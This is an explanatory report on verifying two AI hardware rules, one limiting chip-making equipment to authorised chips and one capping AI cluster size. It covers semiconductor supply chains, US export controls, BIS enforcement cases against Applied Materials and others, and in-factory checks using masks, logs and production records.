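# Verifying what chip-making equipment produces and how many AI chips are linked together

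## How AI chips are made and linked, and what the two rules restrict

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running artificial intelligence models. Most AI chips sit in data centres, and the developers of the largest models connect thousands of them into clusters, sets of chips that work together on one task. Few companies can make these chips, and the largest training runs need many of them, so researchers in AI governance often treat hardware as the main point at which governments could limit AI development. Two of the rules they discuss apply directly to hardware. A factory rule would let the owner of chip-making machines use them only for authorised chips. A cluster rule would cap the number of AI chips that anyone may link together. Both rules are simple to state but harder to check, and checking them depends on how chips are made and linked.

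### From design file to cluster

Engineers at a company such as NVIDIA or Google first design an AI chip, using electronic design automation software to lay out billions of transistors and add circuit blocks licensed from other firms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI hardware, puts this software in the same top tier of controlled items as the most advanced lithography machines. NVIDIA and Google own no chip factories, so they send the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs.

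The foundry or a specialist supplier turns the layout into photomasks, patterned plates that each carry one layer of the design. The factory, or fab, then builds the chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etching machines cut away material along the pattern, deposition machines add new material, and ion implanters change how the silicon conducts. The cycle repeats for each layer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The masks matter to an auditor because they carry the design, whereas an etching machine follows a recipe of gases and timings that can be similar for a phone processor and an AI chip.

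The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. IAPS puts the price of one at up to nearly $400 million and estimates that equipment makes up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Chinese firms cannot buy EUV machines, but they make some AI chips on older equipment, at lower quality and in small numbers. IAPS expects China's 2026 output to be 1–2% of what US companies produce.

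TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, fabricates almost all advanced logic, the processor part of the chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods. The market shares that analysts publish are a looser guide, because they cover contract chipmaking as a whole, older processes included. Even so they show the concentration growing. The research firm TrendForce gave TSMC 64.4% of the market in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, figures that appear in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), and then a record 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A rival firm, Counterpoint Research, arrived at 73% for that quarter and 75% for the next, with Samsung at about 6% and China's SMIC at about 5%, according to Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going On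 With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*

The number of buildings involved is less certain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, refer to dozens of highly advanced fabs. The figures probably differ because the two papers define "advanced" differently, and a regulator would have to choose a definition before it could say how many inspectors it needs.

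A finished wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies. Technicians test the dies and cut the wafer apart, and a packaging plant then joins one or more processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that has to sit right beside the processor. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Only three firms make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The latest market shares cover all DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. For the third quarter of 2026, UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) lists Samsung at 37.8% of revenue, SK Hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6%. The shares for HBM alone may be quite different.

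The supply chain involves few companies up to packaging and many after it. Companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build the chips into servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces NVIDIA's sales through these builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. The data-centre operator installs the servers in racks and connects the racks with cables and switches, which together form the interconnect. Chips have no cluster size until they are connected, so the operator chooses the size and can usually change it later by recabling.

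Operators pay for fast interconnect because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), many thousands of times. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, does not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would take far too long to process the examples, so developers divide both the model and the examples among many chips. Chips that hold different parts of the model pass intermediate results back and forth within every step, and chips that work on different examples have to pool their corrections, called gradients, before the next step can start. When the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Running a finished model is much less demanding, because a small group of chips can hold it and its inputs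 and outputs are mostly text. Scher and Thiergart use this difference in their proposal for links that can carry a model's answers but are too slow for gradients. The number of chips on fast links is thus a rough guide to how large a model an operator can train, though methods for training over slower connections make it less reliable.

### The two rules in plain form

Under the factory rule, whoever holds certain chip-making machines may use them to make only authorised chips. It is an end-use rule, which restricts what someone does with an item after the sale rather than who may buy it. Barnett and colleagues describe inspecting fabs to confirm that they manufacture only authorised designs, or that they stay under a maximum number of chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that manufacturing machines could be locked to one approved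 design until a representative of an international body authorises a different one. That proposal mainly concerns a small security processor that would work alongside an AI chip, so it covers far less than the full range of chips a large foundry makes. US export law already has a similar rule, under which a machine needs a licence if officials suspect that the buyer will use it to make advanced chips.

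A regulator could define "authorised" in two ways. It could publish a list of permitted designs and forbid the rest, so an auditor would have to match everything on the production line to the list. Or it could permit everything except AI chips above some level of performance, so the auditor would have to recognise a forbidden chip, perhaps one that the fab has recorded as something else. A permitted list gives the auditor a clearer test, but it obliges the foundry's customers to register every new phone processor and network chip, including designs they regard as trade secrets.

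The cluster rule bars anyone from linking more than N AI chips. It counts chips per cluster, so a company with ten separate clusters of N chips each would comply. The regulator sets N and must also set a minimum speed for what counts as a link, because the internet already connects nearly every computer to every other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes a networking limit among the terms that a treaty might impose on data centres. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers (*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024).

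### Why restrict use when a government could ban sales

The case for both rules starts from the fact that AI chips and phone chips are made with the same equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC took 68% of its revenue from high-performance computing, a category wider than AI, and 21% from smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The two businesses compete for the same production lines. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) describes TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity (nanometre labels name generations of process technology) as full with AI server work while Apple was stocking up for new iPhones. Lahiri reports that TSMC's Arizona site makes both NVIDIA's AI chips and chips for Apple. A government that kept advanced machines out of a country would therefore hold back its phone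 industry as well as its AI chips.

The finished chips are just as versatile. A university laboratory may want eight of the same chips that a frontier developer links by the tens of thousands. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calls export controls "a blunt instrument" for this reason. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that US controls on high-end AI chips cover more than a dozen countries and restrict harmless uses along with military ones. They argue that if the United States could check how buyers used the chips, its companies might sell more of them without weakening security.

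A sales ban has the advantage of leaving little to inspect. IAPS judges that the most effective equipment controls have been those that kept machines out of China altogether, especially EUV lithography machines. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that rival states could confirm a complete halt to production of new AI chips far more easily than they could confirm what a working fab makes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* records considerable disagreement over whether technical limits on chip use can keep users' work confidential or withstand circumvention. A use rule makes sense where the regulator values the legitimate trade and can inspect the facility, but refusing the sale is safer where the regulator expects a determined government to cheat and cannot get access.

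### What it means to verify a rule

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Enforcement is the response to a violation, such as a fine, a refused licence or sanctions. Avellar and Grunewald make the same distinction but add an investigation between the two, so a suspicious finding leads to a penalty only if the investigation confirms a violation. In practice, verification and enforcement can overlap. For example, a chip that physically cannot connect to chips outside a fixed group prevents a violation and leaves the auditor less to detect. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that double as enforcement tools, because whoever controls them could abuse them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.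 They add that an agreement can make refusing inspection a violation in itself, and that the other parties may presume the refusal hides something worse.

Verification can build confidence but never prove compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, says in its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), that absolute assurance is not possible. It aims to provide credible assurance and to deter violations through the risk of early detection. A check that a clever violator can evade may still be worth having if evasion is slow or expensive.

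Most checks begin with a declaration, which is the inspected party's report of what it has and does. A fab might declare its machines, its designs and its daily count of wafers, while a data centre might declare its chips and provide a map of its cables. The auditor then checks whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. For example, a fab's production log is correct but incomplete if every entry is accurate but a night shift is missing.

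In 1991, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, part of which it had concealed within its declared nuclear activities. IAEA (2015), a booklet on the agency's work, explains that safeguards had worked well on declared material but had left inspectors poorly equipped to find anything undeclared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more information and short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. The glossary now names three things that inspectors try to detect in states under full safeguards, and each has a rough counterpart in chips.

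| What the inspector tries to detect | Nuclear safeguards | Factory rule | Cluster rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared items that go astray | Uranium leaves a declared plant for a weapons programme | A registered lithography machine leaves its fab | AI chips leave a declared cluster for an unrecorded one |
| Undeclared work at a declared site | A reactor produces unreported plutonium | A fab runs a forbidden design between authorised batches | An operator joins two declared clusters with unreported cables |
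| Undeclared sites | A secret enrichment plant | A secret fab | A secret data centre |

Baker and colleagues similarly divide AI verification into three checks: that declared uses of chips comply, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* describes a similar hypothetical scheme for fabs, in which they would report their AI chips and chip-making machines, and inspectors would also look for unreported machines.

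Even after three decades of effort, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still finds it harder to verify that a state has declared all its nuclear material than to verify the material it has declared. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. In 61 others that also had an Additional Protocol in force, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material.

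### Three kinds of auditor

A domestic regulator has the widest access because the fab or data centre is on its territory, and the law can require the owner to keep records, admit inspectors and answer questions under penalty. Many of the methods designed for treaties would also serve such a regulator, as Scher and Thiergart point out, and it would usually be using them against a company, a weaker adversary than a state. But if a government wants its national champion to break the rule, other countries have little reason to believe its inspectors.

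An exporting state has the most leverage before the sale, when it can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. The legal duty continues after the sale (US officials say that "the law follows the goods"), but the state does not automatically get access to check compliance. BIS needs permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect sites in China, according to IAPS. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracing chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires company records and perhaps visits. They propose dividing the work among BIS, exporters and private auditors accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. An exporting state can still watch from outside without permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, customs data, financial records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers as methods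 that need little or no access from the suspected country. These methods may reveal a new fab, but they will rarely show which chip design is on its wafers.

A treaty body has only the access its members have agreed to. Under the IAEA's comprehensive agreements, safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have narrower agreements that cover only listed items, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states offer a list of facilities from which the agency chooses. A chip treaty could take any of these forms, but an inspector whose mandate covered only listed fabs could not check whether any were missing from the list. A treaty body would also face a much more powerful opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume governments willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and want verification and enforcement to raise the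 cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude.

The factory rule would be a modest job for a body like the IAEA, at least by number of sites. In 2014 the IAEA had about 850 safeguards staff for some 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks. Leading-edge fabs number in the tens at most. The cluster rule could require checking far more sites, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect only a small fraction of them to hold AI chips, but an auditor would have to find out which ones do.

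## Tracking chip-making machines after they are sold

Section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, is the closest thing to a factory rule now in force. BIS introduced it in October 2022 and has rewritten it several times. It too is an end-use rule, but its test is how advanced a fab's manufacturing process is. Supplies to a fab that meets the test need a license, whatever chips the fab plans to make. Officials check where machines go and who receives them, and don't need to work out which chips a particular machine produced.

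### Which fabs count as advanced

BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires exporters to get a licence before supplying an item to a fab in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo if they know that the fab makes "advanced-node" chips and will use the item in chip production. The requirement covers any item within US jurisdiction, from etching machines to pressure gauges.

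The definition of "advanced-node" depends on the type of chip. Logic chips qualify if they are made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, or if they use non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and drives, qualifies if it has 128 or more layers of memory cells.

BIS has twice changed its definition of an advanced DRAM fab to cover fabs that could supply HBM, according to its official slides, *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*. The original threshold was an 18-nanometre process. In December 2024 BIS replaced it with two criteria, a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Those figures corresponded to the best dies then going into HBM3, a recent generation of the memory. A month later BIS loosened the limits to 0.0026 square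 micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, which brought in the older HBM2. To distinguish HBM2 production from other DRAM, it also added a third criterion of more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, the vertical connections that stacked memory needs in large numbers. A fab whose chips meet any one of the three criteria is advanced. An auditor with a sample die and a good microscope could in principle check all three, which is not true of a process label such as "7 nanometre".

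Even so, the law classifies the fab, not the chips it makes. If a plant's 7-nanometre line makes phone processors one week and AI chips the next, the plant is advanced in both weeks, and its suppliers need licences in both. A plant that makes a simple AI chip on a 28-nanometre process with flat transistors is not advanced. Packaging and testing do not count as production unless they change the technology level of the chip. Enforcing a rule that allowed only authorised chip types would require distinguishing the first plant's phone processors from its AI chips, and section 744.23 gives neither the exporter nor BIS a reason to do this.

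A test of this kind needs a clear definition of where a fab begins and ends, because workers can carry wafers from one building to the next. According to the BIS slides, it is a warning sign for exporters if the customer's building connects to another building where advanced production takes place. The exporter must then treat the two as one facility unless BIS gives a written opinion to the contrary.

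### What the exporter has to know

The exporter's knowledge triggers the licence requirement. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials may also infer knowledge from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask. If it has asked and still cannot tell whether a fab is advanced, it needs a licence for most chip-making equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS can also require a licence for sales to a named customer by sending the company what exporters call an "is-informed" letter.

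The section covers transfers within a country as well as exports, and the regulations define such a transfer as a change of end use or end user. A Chinese company therefore legally needs a US licence to move an American machine from an old fab to an advanced one, but the move produces no customs entry and perhaps no invoice. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes how companies could buy equipment through older fabs not named in any restriction and then reassign it within the group. US lawmakers cited the same concern as a reason for new legislation in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). To enforce the law as written, a regulator would need some way to learn that the machine had moved.

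The fab test also leaves out some of the most important trade. It does not apply to companies with a special designation on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Those companies face stricter terms set by the list itself. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, they include SMIC, China's leading foundry. For a supplier to SMIC, establishing who the customer is therefore matters more than establishing which process the fab runs. Under the scheme in the BIS slides, foreign-made machines that leave the Netherlands, Japan or Germany for an advanced Chinese fab need no US licence, because those governments run their own controls.

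These arrangements have been fairly stable. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* dates the last substantive change in the equipment controls to December 2024, which is right apart from the adjustment to the DRAM test a month later. BIS issued a large new rule in November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, but its summary covers data centres, foundries and packagers and lists no change for chip-making machines.

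### From the licence application to the site visit

The first check is the licence application, in which the exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. Officials weigh the level of the technology, the customers and any compliance plan. They start from a presumption of denial if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, and of approval if the buyer comes from the United States or a close partner and has no Chinese majority owner. As a result, the advanced fabs in China that hold licences, and so have licence conditions to check, are likely to be mostly foreign-owned.

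For licensed goods worth more than $50,000, which include practically every major machine, the exporter generally also needs an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, in which the buyer declares how it will use the item. Officials can hold the buyer to this statement, but it doesn't prove what the buyer will do. BIS can test it with a pre-licence check, in which an officer looks into the buyer, often by visiting, before BIS decides on the licence. The officer can confirm that the company exists, that it runs the kind of fab it claims to run, and that the order makes sense for a plant of that size.

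Delivery and installation leave better evidence, because a large machine arrives in several parts. The ion implanters that Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, sold to SMIC came as three or four modules built in Massachusetts, plus an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit from Singapore. They could not run safely until workers assembled them inside the fab. Someone therefore has to be present at the machine's first location. An inspector who saw only US export records would miss the Singapore parts, but an installation report would cover the whole machine.

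After delivery, BIS can carry out a post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits the site, finds the machine, checks its serial number against the licence and asks what it is being used for. Around 2024, BIS had about a dozen such officers posted abroad, responsible for every kind of controlled good from aircraft parts to chemicals, and it completed more than a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide. That is thin coverage, although fabs are easier to check than most sites because an officer can inspect dozens of machines in one visit.

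The need for China's consent is the tighter limit. Under an understanding that the two governments reached in 2004, US officers ask the Ministry of Commerce for each visit, and Chinese officials arrange it and go along, so the fab knows that the officer is coming. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which restricts its trade. After a further 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List. The policy penalizes refusals, but the fab still knows about the visit in advance. A fab with several weeks' notice could return a machine to its licensed place, or run an innocent product on the day. A visit is good evidence that the machine still exists and has not gone to another company, but weak evidence of how the fab used it over the previous year.

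### Annual licences for foreign-owned fabs

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all run fabs in China. The United States used to let these fabs receive equipment as "validated end users", without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the companies had to keep records and accept on-site reviews by US officials. BIS withdrew the status in 2025, with effect from 31 December. It said it intended to license what the fabs needed for their existing operations, but not expansions of capacity or upgrades to their technology. The three companies then received annual licences for 2026.

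The change lets officials check each year what each fab is buying. A fab with a standing authorisation could add machines within the agreed categories at any time. With an annual licence, it has to set out its needs for the year, and reviewers can compare them with the previous year's purchases and with the number of wafers the fab is supposed to process. A fab that asked for twice as many deposition chambers without any growth in output would have to explain why.

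A freeze on capacity is also easier to check than a list of permitted chips, because an inspector can count machines and a new production hall is visible from outside. The freeze resembles the version of the factory rule that caps output, and it would not stop a fab from switching existing machines to a different product of the same generation.

### Three cases of illegal supply

Recent penalties show how BIS has learned about breaches. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the largest case in unusual detail. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, mostly without needing a licence. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter about SMIC, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List.

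Applied Materials had already planned for this. Under what it called a "dual-build" process, workers in Massachusetts partly built the main modules of each ion implanter and packed them with almost all the parts needed to complete them. A subsidiary in South Korea finished the assembly, tested the modules and sent them to SMIC. The company's trade staff reasoned that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product outside US jurisdiction. But substantial transformation is a concept from customs law and is not part of the export regulations, so BIS treated the machines as American throughout. It counted 54 illegal shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and two further attempts, worth about $126 million in total. The penalty was $252.5 million, twice that value and the most the statute allows. BIS (2026) adds that the compliance staff and senior executives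 responsible no longer work at the company.

The company's export system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees manually overrode the block whenever an order satisfied their checklist for substantial transformation. Managers feared losing more than $1 billion a year in business, and one warned that competitors were already pursuing SMIC.

Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts sent Applied Materials a subpoena in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment. The company disclosed it in a filing that October, and Reuters reported the investigation a year later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023). BIS sent its own subpoena in November 2023, and the prosecutors sent another in February 2024, according to a later filing described in Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials receives multiple subpoenas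 from US government agencies*. It is not clear from this record what first made the prosecutors suspicious. But the evidence BIS quotes in the order comes from internal emails and company documents, so investigators could build the case in the United States without entering a Chinese fab.

Exyte, a German engineering company that designs and builds fabs, investigated 13 illegal transfers involving its Chinese subsidiary after learning of them, and reported them to BIS. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, which settled the matter in December 2025, lists 884 items that the subsidiary helped supply to SMIC's Beijing unit in 2021 and 2022. The items were 450 flowmeters, 75 exhaust-stack flowmeters, 352 pressure transmitters, six voltage protectors and a logic controller, worth about $2.85 million in total. The subsidiary knew that SMIC would use them to build a fab, but did not realise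 that US law could apply when a supplier in China sold goods to a customer in China. Exyte paid $1.5 million, compared with a possible maximum of more than $5 million. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* links the reduction to the voluntary disclosure. Customs data would have been little help in detecting the violation, because the illegal step took place entirely inside China.

Between 2021 and 2024, Coastal, a smaller equipment maker, sold $400,088 worth of brushes and related products to two SMIC units, mostly through distributors, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). BIS alleged that the company either had no formal export procedures at the time or did not know that it needed a licence. The penalty was $1.7 million.

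In each case the offence was supplying SMIC without a licence. BIS had to prove what the goods were, whether they fell under US law and who received them, and it could do so from invoices, emails and shipping papers. It did not have to show that SMIC used any implanter or flowmeter to make a forbidden chip. Similarly, the order in the Applied Materials case requires the company to complete two internal audits of its shipments of chip-making equipment to and within China, one for 2026 and one for 2027, and send BIS the results. The order does not require an audit of what customers make with the equipment.

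### What the maker can see after the sale

A machine's maker often knows more about it than any government does. Applied Materials said its technology was in every chip factory in the world, and in documents quoted by BIS it claimed "broad insight into what is happening in the global technology sectors." Some of that is marketing, but routine maintenance does produce information an auditor would want.

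Service engineers see the most of a machine after it is sold. They know which building it is in, what is next to it and roughly how heavily it is used. They may also recognise equipment that belongs in another fab. Their access ends when the customer stops calling them, and a customer with something to hide can have its own staff repair the machine.

An auditor could roughly estimate a fab's output from the spare parts it uses. Suppose a lithography machine wears out a certain part after E exposures, each of which prints one layer on one wafer. If the fab replaces k of these parts a year, the machine makes about kE exposures a year. If each finished wafer needs L exposures on machines of that type, the output is about kE/L wafers a year. With invented figures of one million exposures per part, two parts a year and 40 exposures per wafer, the output is 50,000 wafers a year, which the auditor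 could compare with the fab's declared production. The estimate fails if the fab hoards parts or buys them elsewhere. The auditor also cannot use it to tell whether the wafers hold phone chips or AI chips if both need the same number of layers.

Software can supply a more continuous record. Modern machines log their settings, faults and wafer counts, and the machine's maker can read the logs remotely if the customer allows a connection. Chipmakers have good commercial reasons to refuse, because the settings reveal how they achieve their yields. Updates and licence keys also keep the maker in contact with the customer. If a key expired every few months, the fab would have to request a new one, and the maker could first ask where the machine was. BIS clarified its treatment of software keys in December 2024, according to its slides, so exporters already have reason to think of them as controlled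 items.

Japanese machine-tool makers have gone further, fitting some products with relocation detectors that lock a machine if it is moved, until the maker has checked the new site. A similar device on a deposition or etching machine would directly address undisclosed transfers from old fabs to advanced ones, but Section 744.23 does not require one. The lock would also have to resist tampering by an owner with skilled engineers and plenty of time, and it would not stop an owner from keeping the machine in place and using it to make different products.

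The most extreme form of remote control is a switch that turns the machine off. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this. ASML declined to comment. The report is about keeping machines from an invader rather than supervising a customer, and it provides little evidence about the older lithography machines in Chinese fabs. Such a switch could be used to punish a violation only after someone had discovered it.

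The larger problem with relying on makers is that the companies they would be watching pay them. Applied Materials had a compliance department, an automatic block and a long record of licence applications, but it still found a way to ship. An auditor could reduce the problem by requiring makers to hand over service records routinely, so that no manager had to decide whether to report a good customer. This would work better if competing makers had the same duty, but at present they do not even face the same limits on servicing.

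### The fight over servicing

According to ChinaTalk, US law bars Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there. A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, is meant to close this gap.

Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main parts. One would ban exports of immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind below EUV, to any buyer in China. The other would name SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC in the statute and cover all their fabs, subsidiaries and affiliates. Suppliers would need licences to provide those fabs with machines,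 spare parts or technical support, and officials would normally refuse them. Because the restriction would cover the whole corporate group, a company could no longer gain anything by ordering a machine for an old fab and moving it to a new one, so officials would not need to detect such moves.

Under the bill, the United States would first seek matching controls from its allies. The Senate version sets a deadline of 150 days after enactment, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If talks failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself. In late November 2026, the bill's sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence act, and the Dutch foreign minister said his government was working to stop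 it.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines are now running in Chinese fabs. Engineers there expose each wafer several times to print finer patterns than the machines were built for, and Huawei's AI chips depend on this technique. The case for banning parts and updates is that the machines would presumably become less reliable without them. Critics reply that Chinese companies might take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. ASML could also breach new Chinese decrees that penalise foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

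The ban would also deprive auditors of a source of information, because ASML's engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see these machines up close. That loss may be acceptable if the aim is to shut down advanced production. If the aim is to let a fab keep running on condition that it makes only authorised chips, a government would do better to allow servicing, including parts and software, only while the fab admits inspectors and its records hold up. The fab would then have a reason to cooperate long after it had paid for the machine. The engineers could report where each machine was and how many wafers went through it, but an inspector would have to look at the photomasks or the chips themselves to learn what was on the wafers.

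## Checking inside a factory which chips are being made

If a fab makes phone processors and AI chips on the same process, an auditor could not reliably tell them apart using only the logs from etching, deposition and ion-implantation machines. The recipes these machines follow can be much the same for both chips. Engineers adjust the recipes to the product, for example because dense patterns etch differently from sparse ones, but these differences are not a reliable way to identify the chip.

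### Where the design is visible

A chip's design is visible first in the layout file and then on the photomasks. To print a layer, the lithography machine needs a job file that names the mask and lists where on the wafer to repeat the pattern, so it also gives the size of the repeating rectangle. Inspection machines photograph the wafer between steps to look for defects. At the end, each die permanently carries the whole pattern, and technicians test it with a card of fine needles arranged to touch that design's contacts.

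Size is the quickest clue to which chips a factory is making. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A phone processor measures around 100 square millimetres. An inspector could see the difference on a bare wafer without a microscope. Size is a weaker clue for chips like AMD's MI300X, which combines eight compute dies that are each about as big as a phone processor. A regulator that relied on size would encourage other designers to split their chips into smaller dies too.

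The remaining checks are harder if the fab itself is cheating than if a customer is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that foundries have a good view of the designs they make. Analysts can also estimate a chip's performance from its design files or by taking a finished chip apart. An honest foundry could therefore find out that a customer had submitted an AI chip under a false description, and tell the regulator. But if the fab wants to break the rule, perhaps on its government's orders, the auditor has to depend on files, logs and wafers supplied by the suspect.

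### Masks and lithography logs

An auditor could begin with a register of approved mask sets. The designer would submit the layout, experts would confirm that the chip was authorised, and the auditor would keep a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Foundries deliberately distort the layout's shapes on the mask to make them print correctly, so the register would also need the corrected mask data, and the experts would have to check that both versions described the same chip.

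The inspection schemes of Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Barnett and colleagues do not mention masks. The proposal for a mask register is inferred from how fabs work, but it has practical advantages. A new advanced chip needs dozens of masks costing millions of dollars in total, so a violator cannot quickly produce a set. Fabs also inspect masks for defects by comparing them with the data files, so an auditor could choose a few masks at random and watch the fab's machine repeat the comparison.

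A fab could register an AI chip as a network processor and hope that reviewers missed it among billions of transistors. It could also make a second set of masks with the same identifiers as an approved set. The largest foundries run their own mask shops, so there might be no invoice for the second set. Inspecting masks would expose the second set only if the fab showed it to the inspectors.

The lithography logs provide a cross-check because the machine can record the mask's identifier, the wafer's batch and the time whenever it prints a layer. An auditor could look for identifiers that are missing from the register and check that each approved mask printed as many wafers as the fab declared. Duplicate masks would pass the identifier check, but they would push the count for the approved product above its declared output. To hide the excess, the fab would have to delete the extra entries or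 declare output that did not exist.

Deleting the records of a small production run would leave only a short gap. Suppose a forbidden chip needs 20 layers printed on EUV machines that each handle 150 wafers an hour. A run of 100 wafers would take 100 × 20 / 150, or about 13 hours of machine time, which a fab could pass off as maintenance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests fitting instruments to chip-making machines, or to their power supply, to monitor production. An auditor with an independent counter could spot exposures during supposed downtime, but the counter would not identify the mask, and the auditor would still need to find the wafers.

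### Production records and cameras

A modern fab uses a database, usually called a manufacturing execution system, to track every box of wafers from machine to machine. For each box, it records a product code, the planned sequence of steps, measurements taken during production and the final test results. An auditor with access to it could trace one wafer through several hundred steps. To hide a forbidden product, a fab would need to give it a false product code and make the number of steps, the masks, the test programme and the yield plausible for that code.

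Al Shaikh, Bin Monjil and colleagues (2022) argue in *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* that tampering leaves anomalies in the data companies already collect during design, manufacture and testing, and that statistical models could trace an anomaly back to the stage where it arose. They illustrate the method with attack scenarios and do not report a trial in a fab. The method is also meant for a company looking for an intruder, and such a company has no reason to falsify its own data. Under a factory rule, the party supplying the data would itself be under suspicion, so it might have a reason to falsify the data.

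Cryptography solves part of that problem. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, reports a conference talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD. In his scheme, every major manufacturing step would leave a permanent record, digital signatures or hashes would tie the design files and factory data to the finished silicon, and outside auditors would review the result. The talk described a vision rather than a working system, but even a simple version would be useful. If a fab had to send the auditor a hash of its records every night, it could not rewrite them after learning which wafers the auditor wanted to examine.

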